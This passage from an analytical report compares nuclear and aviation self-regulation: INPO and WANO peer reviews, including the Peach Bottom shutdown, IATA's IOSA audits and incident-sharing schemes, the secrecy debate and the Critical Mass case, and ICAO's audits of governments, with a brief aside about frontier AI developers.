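The third source of pressure is the regulator. INPO does not routinely send its evaluations to the NRC, but in 2007 it said that stations were encouraged to let the NRC read the results on site. NRC staff can also observe some evaluations if the utility agrees. The NRC, which can close a plant, may therefore see a poor grade that is hidden from the public.

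### Peach Bottom

Pate's letter shows that INPO tried for more than two years to make the Philadelphia Electric Company improve the two reactors it ran at Peach Bottom, but achieved little until the NRC shut them down.

INPO found clear signs of decline at Peach Bottom in December 1984 and told the chief executive. It moved its next evaluation up to December 1985 and gave the plant a 5, the lowest grade. Pate wrote that standards there were "unacceptably low". The company's managers were so defensive at the exit meeting that he sent the chief executive another letter. The *Peach Bottom Chronology*, compiled by the anti-nuclear group Three Mile Island Alert, quotes him as warning that nothing would improve until the chief executive personally accepted the need for change.

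INPO sent a small team back in April 1986 to check on progress, and Pate met the chief executive and the chief operating officer in private. He was concerned about an error with the control rods, which regulate the chain reaction, and about the operators' lack of training on similar errors at other plants. The NRC was worried too, and its chairman met the chief executive that November. By then INPO had carried out another evaluation, found some improvement and raised the grade to 4.

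The higher grade turned out to be much too generous. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the company to shut the plant because operators had been sleeping in the control room. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed* reports that they had been doing so for at least five months, which means they were already doing so at about the time INPO raised the grade. Operators are unlikely to fall asleep while a visiting team is watching them, so a peer review is a poor way to catch this kind of misconduct.

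In late 1986 Philadelphia Electric hired six engineers from General Electric to work alongside the shifts and make the operators more professional. The operators resented them. The engineers told the company's managers what the operators were doing, and when that had no effect, they told the NRC. *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988) reported that NRC investigators had confirmed enough of the engineers' account to justify the order, including that operators had sometimes left the control room area unattended.

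INPO had more influence once the plant was shut. At the chief executive's request, it set up a panel of five people from the industry to advise on the recovery. In August 1987 Pate told a committee of the company's board that the recovery plan might satisfy the NRC, but that any improvements were unlikely to last because head office had not changed. INPO evaluated the plant again in September and returned it to grade 5. In October, when INPO's staff presented the results of their visits, the chief executive asked, in effect, why they were telling him about all these problems when he had just reorganised the company.

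In December INPO asked to see the company's own investigation into the sleeping. The company resisted, and Pate had to insist. The file contained interviews about video games, rubber-band fights and a time when everyone in the control room was asleep.

Pate then wrote to the board committee on 11 January 1988. He called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", but he mainly blamed senior management. The company had removed the plant manager, supervisors and operators, but nobody at head office seemed to have been held accountable. He also asked the company to send the letter to its insurer, the plant's other owners and the NRC.

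The company's president, John Austin, told the NRC on 29 January that the letter raised no new substantive issues. He resigned five days later, according to Three Mile Island Alert (2019). The timing suggests the letter had an effect, but by then the plant had been shut for ten months and the NRC had already rejected the company's claim that the trouble was confined to the plant.

The NRC fined the company $1.25 million, a record at the time, and proposed fines of $500 to $1,000 for 33 operators, as the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million* reported. The shutdown cost about $250 million, including repairs and replacement electricity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. The first reactor's shutdown ended in May 1989 and the second's in December, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear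 Nappers*.

Peach Bottom is often cited in INPO's favor, because INPO's reviewers saw early that the company was badly managed. I think it also shows the limits of self-regulation. INPO had given the plant the worst possible grade, written to the chief executive and met him in person, but the reactors were still running when the engineers went to the NRC.

### WANO's weaker hold on its members

WANO has less power than INPO because its members are spread over many countries, with different insurers and regulators. INPO's members are American utilities that share an insurer and answer to one national regulator, the NRC, and there are few enough of them that their chief executives can all meet together. If a company ignores a bad review, WANO can complain to its chief executive and ask other members to press it, but it has no equivalent of the NRC to turn to if that fails.

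WANO's threat to expel a member is also weak. Its managing director said in 2011 that he could not imagine doing so. Keeping a bad operator in the association lets other members monitor it, but a company that knows WANO will never expel it has less reason to accept unwelcome advice.

WANO can still use national bodies where they exist. INPO runs WANO's reviews in the United States, where a poor result has the consequences described above. Elsewhere, the consequences depend on the company, its government and its regulator.

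### Changes after Fukushima

By February 2010 WANO had reviewed every commercial nuclear plant in the world at least once, including Fukushima Daiichi, which a tsunami struck 13 months later. The reviews focused on how people ran a plant. WANO's scope did not include the hazards a plant was designed to withstand, such as a tsunami of a given height.

WANO set up a commission after the accident, and its members unanimously approved the commission's recommendations in October 2011. The main changes were:

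- WANO set out to shorten the interval between reviews from six years to four.
- New reactors must have a peer review before they start up. WANO based a specialist team in Hong Kong for this, since most of the new reactors were in China.
- Every member has its headquarters reviewed. In 2016 WANO expected to finish the first round by the end of 2017.
- Reviewers consider how a plant manages the limits of its design and how well it has prepared for an emergency, though they do not tell it to change the design.
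- Chief executives receive a number that ranks their plant's performance after a review, much as INPO's members do.
- WANO's London office has more control over the regional centres, to make their reviews more consistent.

Prozesky said only that WANO would now have "a better chance" of noticing problems like those at Fukushima. That seems about right, because a team reviewing flood defences may ask why a sea wall isn't higher, but WANO cannot order the company to build a new one.

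### The scheme in 2025 and 2026

INPO's reviews have become lighter for good plants. By early January 2019 it had tried a new format at Prairie Island in Minnesota. A smaller team went back to the plant to check the findings before INPO finished the report, according to the Utilities Service Alliance's *New INPO evaluation process pilots at Prairie Island* (2019). In 2021 INPO replaced its own mid-cycle evaluations with the continuum site visits. Far fewer American plants now receive poor grades, according to INPO's chapter in the NRC report, so it makes sense for INPO to spend more of its time on those that do.

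Even so, INPO is finding further improvement difficult. The industry wants to halve the number of serious events caused by problems with equipment, operations, maintenance and engineering by 2030, compared with 2021, and INPO admits that this is "proving to be challenging".

INPO remains close to the regulator. A photograph in Gallier's interview shows the NRC's chairman, David Wright, on stage with INPO's Jeff Place at INPO's conference for chief executives in November 2025. INPO is supposed to give WANO its standards, guidelines and event reports, but increasingly complicated American export controls have reduced what it can share in recent years.

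## How airlines are audited as a condition of membership

The IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA) checks airlines against a written list of standards. IATA publishes the names of those that pass and expels members that do not. WANO relies more on its reviewers' judgement, keeps the results private and has shown no wish to expel anyone. Unlike WANO's reviews, IOSA is also meant to save members money.

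### Why airlines wanted a common audit

Airlines rely on one another's safety even when they compete. Under a code-share agreement, an airline sells tickets under its own flight number for a flight that another airline operates. If that flight crashes, some of the victims will be customers of an airline that had no control over the aircraft. Before IOSA, each airline audited its partners separately, so an airline with many partners went through many audits.

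The number of audits grows quickly with the number of partners. If ten airlines all sell seats on each other's flights and each audits the other nine, they carry out 90 audits. With a common audit that they all trust, they need only ten, one for each airline.

IATA began the IOSA project in 2001. Task forces of safety and quality experts wrote the first standards in 2002 and 2003, working with regulators from the United States, Canada, Europe and Australia. In September 2003 Qatar Airways became the first airline to join the registry.

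The number of audits IOSA has saved is uncertain. In 2023 IATA put it at about 15,000, nearly four for every IOSA audit carried out by then, but its page about requesting audit reports gives a figure of over 6,400. The higher figure counts shared questionnaires as well as shared reports, which may explain part of the difference. The evidence is firmer for a similar scheme covering the companies that load and service aircraft at airports. Twenty-one airline groups reported in 2024 that this scheme had allowed them to cancel 446 audits, according to an IATA fact sheet (2026).

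### What the standards require

The IOSA manual now contains 916 standards in eight areas: organisation and management, flight operations, flight dispatch, maintenance, cabin operations, ground handling, cargo and security. It also contains recommended practices, some of which IATA later turns into standards.

Most of IOSA's technical requirements come from the annexes to the Chicago Convention, which set out ICAO's standards for governments. IOSA applies them directly to airlines, which matters most in countries where the government has been slow to write the standards into law or does little to enforce them.

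IATA's rules on reporting accidents show how a general ICAO text becomes a specific duty for an airline. ICAO's Annex 13 defines an "accident" and a "serious incident". IATA's *IOSA Program Manual (IPM)* (2024), which contains the rules for running the scheme, uses these definitions but spells out what a registered airline must do:

- It must report the event to IATA, with all the details, within 30 days of learning about it.
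- It must do so even if the aircraft was one that the audit does not cover.
- It must report anything that could meet ICAO's definition, even if the authorities have not yet decided how to classify the event.

The last requirement means IATA does not have to wait for an official investigation, which can be slow. Only 58% of the accidents between 2019 and 2023 have led to a final report, according to Asian Aviation's *IATA outlines safety priorities* (2025).

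When IATA draws on both American and European regulations for an IOSA standard, it adopts the less stringent requirement. Before IATA adds a standard that does not come from ICAO, its safety department should carry out a formal risk assessment. These rules make it easier for airlines from many countries to accept the same standards, but they also make IOSA more of a minimum than INPO's standards, which describe excellence.

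IATA normally publishes a new edition of the standards each April, and it takes effect the following January. The IATA summary of changes for 2026 includes updates on volcanic ash training and the jamming and faking of GPS signals. Reports of interference with satellite navigation more than tripled between 2021 and 2024.

An airline has to show that it has both documented and implemented each standard. For example, an auditor might look in the airline's manual for training on volcanic ash, then check the records to see whether its pilots have taken it. An airline can fail if nobody follows a good procedure in its manual, or if its staff do the right thing but the manual does not require it.

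### How an audit works

Before the auditors arrive, the airline goes through the standards one by one, notes which of its own documents covers each, and audits itself to find any gaps. It sends IATA the completed list and its manuals at least three weeks before the audit. The airline pays the full cost of the audit. It may object to one of the auditors without giving a reason, if it does so at least 90 days in advance.

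The auditors then visit the airline's operational headquarters or a main base, where they can question managers and other staff. They record each failure to meet a requirement, with the evidence for it. The airline replies with a plan to correct the failures and later sends proof that it has carried it out.

A new applicant joins the registry only after it has corrected every finding and IATA has verified the corrections and checked the audit report. The audit expires 16 months after the auditors' closing meeting. The airline has to close its last finding at least 15 days before then, because IATA needs at least that long to release the report.

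Registration lasts two years, and the airline needs another audit to renew it. In the meantime, it must update its profile every six months and tell IATA about major changes, such as a merger, a new type of aircraft or a suspension by its regulator. It must also report serious financial difficulties, presumably because an airline short of money may cut spending on training or maintenance. IATA can order an extra audit between renewals.

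The public can see which airlines are on the registry, but not what the auditors found. The airline owns the audit report and IATA keeps it. Other airlines, including potential code-share partners, can ask to see it, as can regulators and companies.

### Who carries out the audits

For many years, outside firms accredited by IATA did the audits. In November 2006, IATA said that eight commercial firms were competing for the work and that it managed the quality of their audits. Each airline chose its own firm, which created a risk that firms would compete by being lenient.

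Under the rules that took effect in October 2024, only IATA conducts the audits, so an airline can no longer look for a lenient auditor. However, IATA belongs to the airlines it audits, and each of them is also a paying customer. IATA allows qualified outside bodies with a good reason to review how it manages the programme, which gives a sceptical regulator some means of checking.

### The 2006 membership requirement

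By March 2006, two and a half years after the launch, IATA had 98 airlines on the registry. In June its members voted unanimously to make IOSA a condition of membership. New members would have to pass before they joined, and existing members had three deadlines, which IATA later summarised:

| Deadline | What existing members had to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2006 | Sign a contract for an audit |
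| 31 December 2007 | Complete the audit |
| 31 December 2008 | Correct everything the auditors had found |

IATA explained the policy in an article published by the Flight Safety Foundation (2006): "Airlines that do not meet this standard have no place in IATA."

IATA acted on the first deadline almost immediately. In the second week of January 2007, its director general, Giovanni Bisignani, sent termination letters to six airlines in Latin America, Asia and Russia that had not hired an auditor, according to the trade publication FlightGlobal. He described the airlines as very small. Another 111 of IATA's 250 members had signed a contract for an audit but had not yet had one.

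About half of IATA's members waited until 2007 for their audits, and auditors completed 230 that year, FlightGlobal reported. The delay was especially marked in sub-Saharan Africa, where only six of IATA's 29 members had been audited by the end of September 2006, according to Breaking Travel News' *African airlines prep for IOSA deadline*.

Correcting the faults took longer than finding them. An airline that did not close its audit within 12 months had to start again, and three had already missed that limit when IATA's director of safety, Mike O'Brien, spoke to FlightGlobal. Every member had been audited by the middle of 2008, according to IATA's *Annual Report 2008* (2008). Yet early in 2009 IATA was still checking the corrections of 21 airlines, and FlightGlobal reported that many of them would lose their membership on 31 March.

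Ding and Li count 21 airlines that left IATA between 2006 and 2008, though these may not be the same 21. Of the airlines they count, nine ceased operating and seven of the other twelve later rejoined.

We can learn little about IOSA from the nine closures, because airlines often go out of business and one that is about to close has no reason to pay for an audit. The seven airlines that rejoined are better evidence, because IATA requires new members to pass the audit before they join. These airlines presumably met the standard in the end and thought membership was worth the effort. The other five apparently kept operating without membership.

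IATA was therefore willing to expel members, unlike WANO. But at least the first six airlines it expelled were so small that IATA lost little. Expelling a large airline would be harder because IATA would lose more dues and influence.

### Help for the weakest airlines

IATA also set aside $3 million over 2005–2007 for the Partnership for Safety, a programme that helped members from developing countries raise their standards and prepare for the audit. Half of the money was for 2007, when members had to complete their audits. Bisignani told FlightGlobal that Russia was the biggest problem, followed by Africa.

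This was a small programme. If IATA had divided the whole $3 million among the 117 members still unaudited in January 2007, each would have received about $26,000. That might pay for some training and advice, but it would cover little of the cost of replacing old aircraft. The airlines had to pay for most of the improvements themselves.

IATA thus combines the two types of association that Ding and Li describe. Like a certification club, it publishes a list of the airlines that meet its standard and excludes members that do not. IATA said that the 2006 requirement defined it as a "quality association". But its spending on its weakest members was more typical of a reputation collective.

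The mixture suits the industry because outsiders can partly tell airlines apart. Passengers, code-share partners and regulators can avoid one airline and use others, so a safe airline can gain from a public mark of quality. But a crash may also make people nervous about flying in general, or about other airlines from the same country, which gives safe airlines some reason to help less safe ones.

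An airline that IATA expels can keep flying without regular audits as long as its government allows it. IATA reduces this problem by letting non-members join its registry of audited airlines.

IOSA also puts less pressure on good performers than INPO's grades do, because its registry does not rank airlines. An airline that barely meets the standards appears on the same list as the best in the world.

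### Why airlines outside IATA register

In May 2026 the registry contained 449 airlines, 94 of which were not IATA members. (The remaining 355 are slightly fewer than the 370 or so members IATA claims, although it says that all its members are registered.) The 94 pay for an audit that IATA cannot force on them, as well as an administration fee, presumably because registration brings them business.

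Much of that business comes from other airlines. The three global airline alliances require their members to register. IOSA is also the usual standard for code-sharing, charter flights and wet leases, in which an airline hires an aircraft with its crew. An unregistered airline may have to persuade each potential partner to audit it separately.

Regulators add to the pressure. The US Federal Aviation Administration uses IOSA when deciding whether to approve a foreign airline as a code-share partner. The European Union's safety agency uses it when authorising airlines from outside the EU, and China's regulator includes it in its guidance on auditing Chinese airlines' foreign partners. In 2006 General Rosende, the head of Chile's civil aviation authority, said that within the year Chile would require IOSA from any airline applying for an operating certificate.

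By 2023, 14 countries had included IOSA in their regulations. IATA's 2026 fact sheet lists agreements with 31 aviation authorities, compared with about 27 in 2023. These agreements only acknowledge the benefits of the audit, so they are weaker than a legal requirement. Nick Careen, IATA's head of operations and safety, said in 2023 that more than 40 governments used IOSA in their oversight or intended to, but that many more did not.

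It is less clear whether insurers reward registration. The fact sheet names airlines and regulators that rely on IOSA and an accounting standard for investors that includes it, but does not mention insurers. INPO's grades, by contrast, affect what American nuclear plants pay for insurance.

IATA has had much less success with a similar assessment for airlines that fly very small aircraft (maximum take-off weight below 5,700 kilograms). Only 13 airlines were on its registry in April 2026, even though IATA promotes it as a marketing advantage. Small operators may have less money to spend on an assessment, and they probably also have fewer partners who ask for one.

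### Risk-based audits

In 2022 IATA began replacing its standard audit with one that focuses on each airline's greatest risks, a change it says it completed in 2024. IATA now decides which standards matter most based on hazards across the industry, then adjusts the list to the airline's own operations. For example, an airline that carries a lot of dangerous cargo might face more questions about cargo than one that carries mainly holidaymakers.

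IATA carried out 229 of these audits in 2025. The 449 airlines renew every two years, which requires about 225 audits a year, so the new format appears to have almost completely replaced the old one. Asian Aviation reported that the new format had led to more than 8,000 corrective actions by October 2025.

The 2025 audits found twice as many failures on average as conventional audits, although the auditors checked fewer standards. This suggests the conventional audits missed many failures. However, IATA took over the auditing from outside firms around the same time and changed the skills it expects of auditors, so some of the increase may come from stricter auditors rather than the new choice of standards.

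The new audits also include a "maturity assessment", in which auditors judge how effective an airline's safety systems are, in addition to whether they meet the standards. Two airlines could both have a system for reporting hazards, for instance, but only one might act on the reports. This makes IOSA a little more like a nuclear peer review, with the same difficulty that auditors can disagree more easily about how well a system works than about whether it exists.

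## Confidential reporting of incidents and performance

Reviewers and auditors visit a plant or airline only every few years, and much can go wrong between visits, so the associations also collect reports of incidents, including near misses. Most firms will never have a serious accident, so they have to learn mainly from other firms' mistakes. The associations share the reports among members but keep most of them from the public.

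### How a report travels between nuclear plants

Suppose workers at an American nuclear plant open the wrong valve and drain a tank that the reactor would need in an emergency. A supervisor notices in time and nobody is hurt. INPO has a system for such cases, the Significant Event Evaluation and Information Network. The D.C. Circuit's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1992) describes how it worked at the time. INPO asked the plant's employees for candid comments, analysed what had happened, and sent a report to its members, certain other companies in the industry and the NRC. None of them could pass the report on without INPO's consent.

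WANO does the same worldwide. WANO's *Significant Operating Experience Reports (SOERs)* describes four kinds of document, which the table applies to the valve.

| Document | Contents | What another plant might do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Significant Event Report | A detailed analysis of a significant event | Check whether its own valves are easy to confuse |
| Significant Operating Experience Report | The main causes of important events or trends, with recommendations | Relabel its valves, if WANO recommends it after similar mistakes at several plants |
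| Just-in-time report | A short briefing with questions to discuss | Give it to a crew about to work on similar valves |
| Hot Topic report | A summary of a worsening trend or a particular event | Use the guide that comes with it to assess itself |

According to Dixon, in *New Significant Operating Experience Report Workshops in Paris*, WANO members must act on the recommendations as a condition of membership, and the next peer review team checks whether they have. Without that check, a busy plant could file the report without acting on it.

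In *Building on the past*, published in Nuclear Engineering International, WANO's Peter Prozesky said that members had begun reporting more events to one another, which he took as a sign of greater openness. He is probably right, but the increase could also mean that more events are happening, and outsiders don't have the data to tell which.

### How airlines share incidents

IATA's system relies on removing names from reports. In 2001 IATA launched STEADES, which its *STEADES FAQ* describes as a database of "de-identified incident reports from participating airlines". Its successor, the Incident Data eXchange (IDX), covers flight, cabin, ground and security incidents. IATA has also moved its older database of damage to parked and taxiing aircraft into IDX, according to AviationPros' *An Analytical Approach to Ground Damage* (2020).

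If a crew reports that another aircraft came too close, the airline can send the report to IATA. Other participants see it only in totals that do not identify the airline. They can compare their own rate of such incidents with everyone else's, but they cannot find out which airline is doing worst. In the nuclear associations, by contrast, the members' chief executives see one another's grades by name.

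IDX holds over 1.5 million reports from 292 organisations and receives 40,000 more each month, according to DataIQ's *Grand Prix*, an award announcement that probably relies on IATA's own figures. That averages about 137 reports per organisation per month, so most of them must describe minor events. Together, reports of minor events can reveal a hazard that no single airline has met often enough to notice.

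IATA also pools data recorded by aircraft, which do not depend on anyone's willingness to report. Airlines routinely download these data after flights and send them to IATA, which processes them in a common way so that "hard landing" means the same thing at every airline. Asian Aviation reported that such data from 217 airlines revealed a sudden increase in collision-avoidance alerts at a Latin American airport early enough for people to act on it.

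Airlines that contribute to IATA's exchanges get free access to the pooled data, so they have a reason to take part even if they are not concerned about the industry's reputation.

### Protection for the people who report

A pilot who admits a mistake may be admitting to breaking the law. The United States deals with this problem through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which began in 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish pilots, pays for the system, but NASA runs it.

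Suppose a pilot descends below the altitude assigned by air traffic control. The pilot sends a report to NASA, which date-stamps the strip of the form bearing the pilot's name and returns it. NASA's analysts remove details that could identify the people and companies involved, and replace the exact date and time with the month and a part of the day. The account can then go into a public, searchable database. If the FAA later learns of the descent from another source, the pilot can produce the strip. The FAA may still record a violation, but it will normally impose no penalty if the pilot reported within ten days and the violation was unintentional. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

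Airlines have their own version, the Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP). A committee with members from the airline, the FAA and usually the employees' union reads each report and decides how to respond, for example by sending the pilot for more training instead of punishing them. Unlike ASRS, ASAP lets the airline deal with the particular crew or procedure, but employees have to trust both their employer and the regulator.

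Another scheme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), combines data from many airlines with the FAA's own. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, holds the data, and the FAA has agreed not to use them to punish airlines. The FAA can so study near misses across the whole industry without giving airlines a reason to hide them.

### The case for secrecy

People who fear blame keep quiet about mistakes, and there is good evidence that this happens in nuclear plants. *Nuclear Power in a Warming World*, a 2007 report by the Union of Concerned Scientists, says that about 20% of the workforce at the Millstone plant and 15% at Davis-Besse were reluctant to raise safety concerns while those plants were shut down. The NRC usually makes owners take action when the figure reaches 10% in any department. These workers presumably feared their managers more than press coverage. The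 Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) protects people like them by removing their names, but still publishes what happened.

Companies have reason to keep incidents quiet, because rivals, insurers and lawyers could use a frank report against them. WANO therefore signs a confidentiality agreement with every member. Prozesky explained in World Nuclear News' *WANO sees harmonisation as a key goal for nuclear operators* that outsiders with a legitimate reason to see its findings must sign one too, and that the agreements cover praise as well as criticism. Removing names, as IATA does, would not be enough for WANO, because there are so few reactors that a detailed account of an event would often identify the plant. There are even fewer frontier AI developers, so their reports would probably be at least as hard to anonymise.

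Defenders of secrecy can also argue that a published ranking would harm good plants along with bad ones. That is possible, but the NRC has published assessments of every American reactor since 2000 with no obvious damage to the good ones. A ranking by the operators themselves might cause more alarm, because people would take it as an admission.

These arguments justify different amounts of secrecy. Fear of blame is a reason to leave out workers' names, and fear of a damaging ranking is a reason not to publish grades. Only the claim that companies would stop being frank could justify hiding everything, and that claim is the hardest to test.

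After Fukushima, WANO's governors considered at length whether to publish its findings. The IAEA was already publishing its own expert teams' reviews of nuclear plants. The governors decided that WANO would explain why and how it works but keep its findings private. Prozesky defended the decision by saying that WANO can be "far more aggressive and forthright" if its criticism stays private. Outsiders can't check this by comparing WANO's and the IAEA's reports on the same plant, because they can read only the IAEA's.

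### What outsiders cannot find out

Prozesky hoped that explaining WANO's methods would give the public some confidence that the industry polices itself strongly, but it can give only a little. People may know that a team spent three weeks at a plant and still have no way to tell whether the team was right. INPO's 1986 grade for Peach Bottom was much too generous, and outsiders know this only because a letter from INPO's president became public. INPO also did not tell the people who lived near the plant that it had given the reactors its lowest grade, though they had more at stake than most of the executives who knew.

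Secrecy can also reduce what the regulator tells the public. GAO's *NRC's Relationship With INPO*, a 1991 report by the US Congress's audit office, found about 12 cases in two years in which the NRC did not issue a notice about a safety problem that INPO had already alerted the industry to. The plants got the warning either way, but the NRC's notices were public and INPO's reports were not. Twelve notices are not many, and avoiding duplication was sensible, but the public learned less than it would have if INPO had not alerted the industry.

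The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group that campaigns for stricter nuclear safety, criticizes WANO and argues that oversight has to be independent of the industry. It cites a 2023 incident at the Quad Cities plant in Illinois, in which water drained from a reactor. According to the group's *Coverup of 2023 Quad Cities Accident Confirms Independent Nuclear Power Oversight Needed*, a senior operator lied to NRC inspectors for ten days about the cause. The plant's owner, Constellation, did not notify the public until January 2025, nearly two years after the event.

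Quad Cities is strong evidence against relying on operators to tell the public what has gone wrong, but weaker evidence against WANO or INPO, because the operator deceived a regulator with the power to punish him. Publishing peer reviews would not have made him more honest, though it might have helped neighbours judge how well the plant was run before the incident.

### The Critical Mass case

American courts spent eight years considering whether the public could read INPO's reports. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, an anti-nuclear group, asked the NRC for copies under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government documents. The NRC refused, citing the Act's exemption for confidential commercial information.

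Under a 1974 precedent, the NRC had to show that publication would probably make it harder for the government to get information it needed, or substantially harm the competitive position of whoever had supplied it. The first was difficult to show because the NRC admitted that it could order the utilities to hand over the reports. But publication could still make the reports less useful if employees became less willing to talk to INPO. In 1991 three judges of the federal appeals court in Washington asked for testimony on this point from ordinary plant employees.

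The court never got that testimony, because the NRC and INPO asked for a rehearing, and in August 1992 the full court ruled for them by seven votes to four. It held that information a company voluntarily gives the government is confidential if the company would not customarily release it to the public. The majority called it "a matter of common sense" that publication would discourage companies from cooperating. They may well have been right, but under their ruling the court no longer needed evidence of it.

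The campaigners also claimed that the NRC had planned to make utilities report much more, and had dropped the plan when INPO took over the voluntary system and offered the NRC access. The majority did not decide whether this was true, but answered that the Act does not require an agency to use its powers in the way that makes the most information public. If the claim was true, the voluntary system had replaced a planned mandatory one whose reports the public would have had a better chance of reading.

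Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who joined the Supreme Court the following year, wrote the dissent. She objected that a company could now make information confidential merely by withholding it for long enough to establish a custom. She also pointed out that the reports would show how well the NRC was doing its job, the kind of information the Act exists to reveal. In 2019 the Supreme Court moved the law further from her position by abandoning the 1974 test even for information that companies have to supply.

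### Partial alternatives

An association could publish industry averages and keep each member's results private. WANO already does something like this when it announces that most of the industry is meeting its goals. Averages show whether the industry as a whole is improving, but they can hide a poor performer. The 11 plants' forced loss rates given earlier average about 1.9%. If ten of the plants each lowered their rates by 0.2 percentage points and the worst plant's rate rose from 6% to 8%, the average would not change.

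Associations can also publish lessons without the reports behind them. Governments have their own exchange of nuclear incident reports, which the IAEA runs with the OECD. A public overview of the reported events, listed on PreventionWeb, groups the lessons under human performance, equipment, and management and oversight. These lessons are useful to engineers but do not help anyone judge a particular plant. Countries do not always report in proportion to the number of plants they have, according to GlobalSpec's *Nuclear Safety*, so even a government-run exchange is incomplete.

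Disclosure to the regulator alone is more promising, because the regulator can act on a bad grade without alarming anyone. But it works only if the regulator is competent and willing to act, and the Union of Concerned Scientists has doubts about the NRC on both counts. In a 2002 survey by the NRC's inspector general, nearly half the agency's staff said they could not raise concerns about plant safety without fear of retaliation. In *U.S. Nuclear Safety Improving, but NRC Withholding Safety Data and Punishing Whistleblowers*, the group later accused the agency of withholding safety data that were not sensitive. WANO has a further difficulty because its members answer to dozens of regulators, some much weaker than the NRC.

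Publishing reports after a delay would do the most to let outsiders check the associations. The IAEA normally releases its reviews after about 90 days unless the government concerned objects. WANO could wait much longer, perhaps ten years, by which time many of the managers would have moved on and the plant would have had at least two more reviews. Researchers could then see whether low grades had preceded serious incidents and whether reviewers had missed obvious problems. Some employees might still be less frank if they knew the report would eventually be public. A ten-year delay would also leave the plant's neighbours dependent on the regulator to see a bad grade and act on it.

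## What ICAO, the IAEA and national regulators add

National regulators can close a power station or ground an airline, which no association can do. But some regulators lack the staff or the independence to use these powers well, and a weak regulator endangers people in other countries too. Governments therefore check one another's regulators through ICAO and, less strictly, through the IAEA. The table compares these two public bodies with the associations.

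| | ICAO | IATA | IAEA | WANO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it check? | Governments | Airlines | Regulators and power stations | Nuclear operators |
| What force do its standards have? | Binding by treaty, but a state can notify a difference | Condition of membership | None, unless a state writes them into law | None in law; members agree to work towards them |
| Who inspects? | ICAO's auditors, many on loan from governments | IATA's auditors | International experts, including regulators' staff | Staff of other operators |
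| How often? | No fixed interval | Every two years | When a government asks | Every four years, with a follow-up after two |
| Who sees the result? | The public sees scores, governments see details | The public sees who passed, other airlines can ask for the report | Usually the public, after about 90 days | Almost nobody outside WANO |
| What happens after a failure? | ICAO names the worst cases, and other states may act | The airline loses its registration and membership | The government decides | Other members press the operator to improve |

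### How an ICAO standard takes effect

A council of governments adopts ICAO's standards as annexes to the Chicago Convention. The annexes also contain recommended practices, which states should follow but do not have to.

Under Article 38 of the convention, a government that finds it impracticable to follow a standard may depart from it, but must notify ICAO of the difference between the standard and its own practice. Nearly 200 governments can agree on a standard more easily because none of them has to accept it in full. Foreign airlines can also learn from the notices what to expect. States also notify ICAO when their rules are stricter than the standard, so a difference doesn't always mean weaker rules.

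A recent change to ICAO's standards on accident investigation shows how slowly the process can work. The change requires governments to give investigators immediate and unrestricted access to all evidence. According to The Tribune's *Global aviation body tightens rules for independent probes*, it applies only from 23 November 2028, to give countries time to amend their laws. A country whose prosecutors can keep investigators away from the wreckage has until then to change its law or tell ICAO that it will not comply.

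ICAO cannot fine a country that does neither. For decades it also had no systematic way of finding out which countries these were.

### How ICAO audits governments

In 1999 ICAO launched the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP), which examines how well each state supervises its own aviation. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* describes how auditors work through standard questions, each belonging to one of eight "critical elements" of oversight. The table illustrates these elements with invented questions about pilot fatigue, which every state has to regulate.

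| Critical element | Example of a question |
|---|---|
| Legislation | Does the law let inspectors see an airline's rosters? |
| Regulations | Do the regulations limit flying hours? |
| State system | Does the regulator have enough money and staff to check them? |
| Qualified staff | Have the inspectors had training on fatigue? |
| Guidance and tools | Do they have a written procedure for checking a roster? |
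| Licensing | Did the regulator check the airline's fatigue rules before it let the airline fly? |
| Surveillance | Does it still check the rosters? |
| Resolution of safety issues | Does it make the airline correct what the inspectors find? |

If the auditors do not get enough evidence for a satisfactory answer, they record a finding. The state's score is the percentage of applicable questions with satisfactory answers. A state with 600 applicable questions and 150 findings, for example, would score 75%. The score goes up once ICAO verifies that the state has corrected a finding. ICAO can check a new law from its headquarters in Montreal, but it has to send a team to check whether inspectors are carrying out inspections.

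The average score was about 68% at the end of 2024, according to a working paper ICAO (2025) prepared for its assembly. States scored only 57% on resolving safety issues and 63% on surveillance, which suggests that many governments find it easier to pass aviation laws than to enforce them.

The score's weakness is that it gives a missing training record the same weight as a failure to ground a dangerous airline. So ICAO singles out the worst cases as "significant safety concerns", which it defines as those in which a state lets a firm keep operating below the minimum requirements, at immediate risk to international aviation. Nine such concerns were open at the end of 2024, in Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe. Zimbabwe has since resolved one about its air navigation services, according to ATC News' *Zimbabwe successfully resolves its International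 Civil Aviation Organization Significant Safety Concerns (SSC)* (2026).

Anyone can compare countries' scores on ICAO's website, whereas INPO makes similar comparisons among chief executives in private. The page, *USOAP Results*, cautions that a significant safety concern reflects poor supervision by the state and does not necessarily mean that an airline or airport is unsafe. The full audit reports have been harder to see. The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) found that other governments could read them on a secure website, but each state chose whether to show the public the whole report or a one-page chart.

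ICAO does not audit often enough to keep the scores up to date. It carried out 36 full audits between 2022 and 2024, and at that rate it would need 16 years to audit all 193 member states. It starts with the states where it sees the most risk and checks others through shorter visits and documents. Even so, an old score can be badly misleading. When ICAO compared some states' scores with their previous ones, 25 had risen by an average of 11 points and 17 had fallen by an average of 17 points.

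States can also put off an audit. ICAO postponed ten safety activities at states' request in those three years, and many of the requests came too late for it to prepare an audit of another country instead. ICAO can now respond by demanding information and, as a last step, declaring a significant safety concern. But it depends on governments for voluntary contributions and many of its auditors, so it is poorly placed to be harsh with them.

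According to the Flight Safety Foundation, an ICAO report using audit data up to the end of 2010 found that the scores correlated with accident rates. This is some evidence that the scores are meaningful, but it does not prove that better oversight prevents accidents. Richer countries tend to have well-staffed regulators as well as newer aircraft and better airports, and any of these could explain the correlation.

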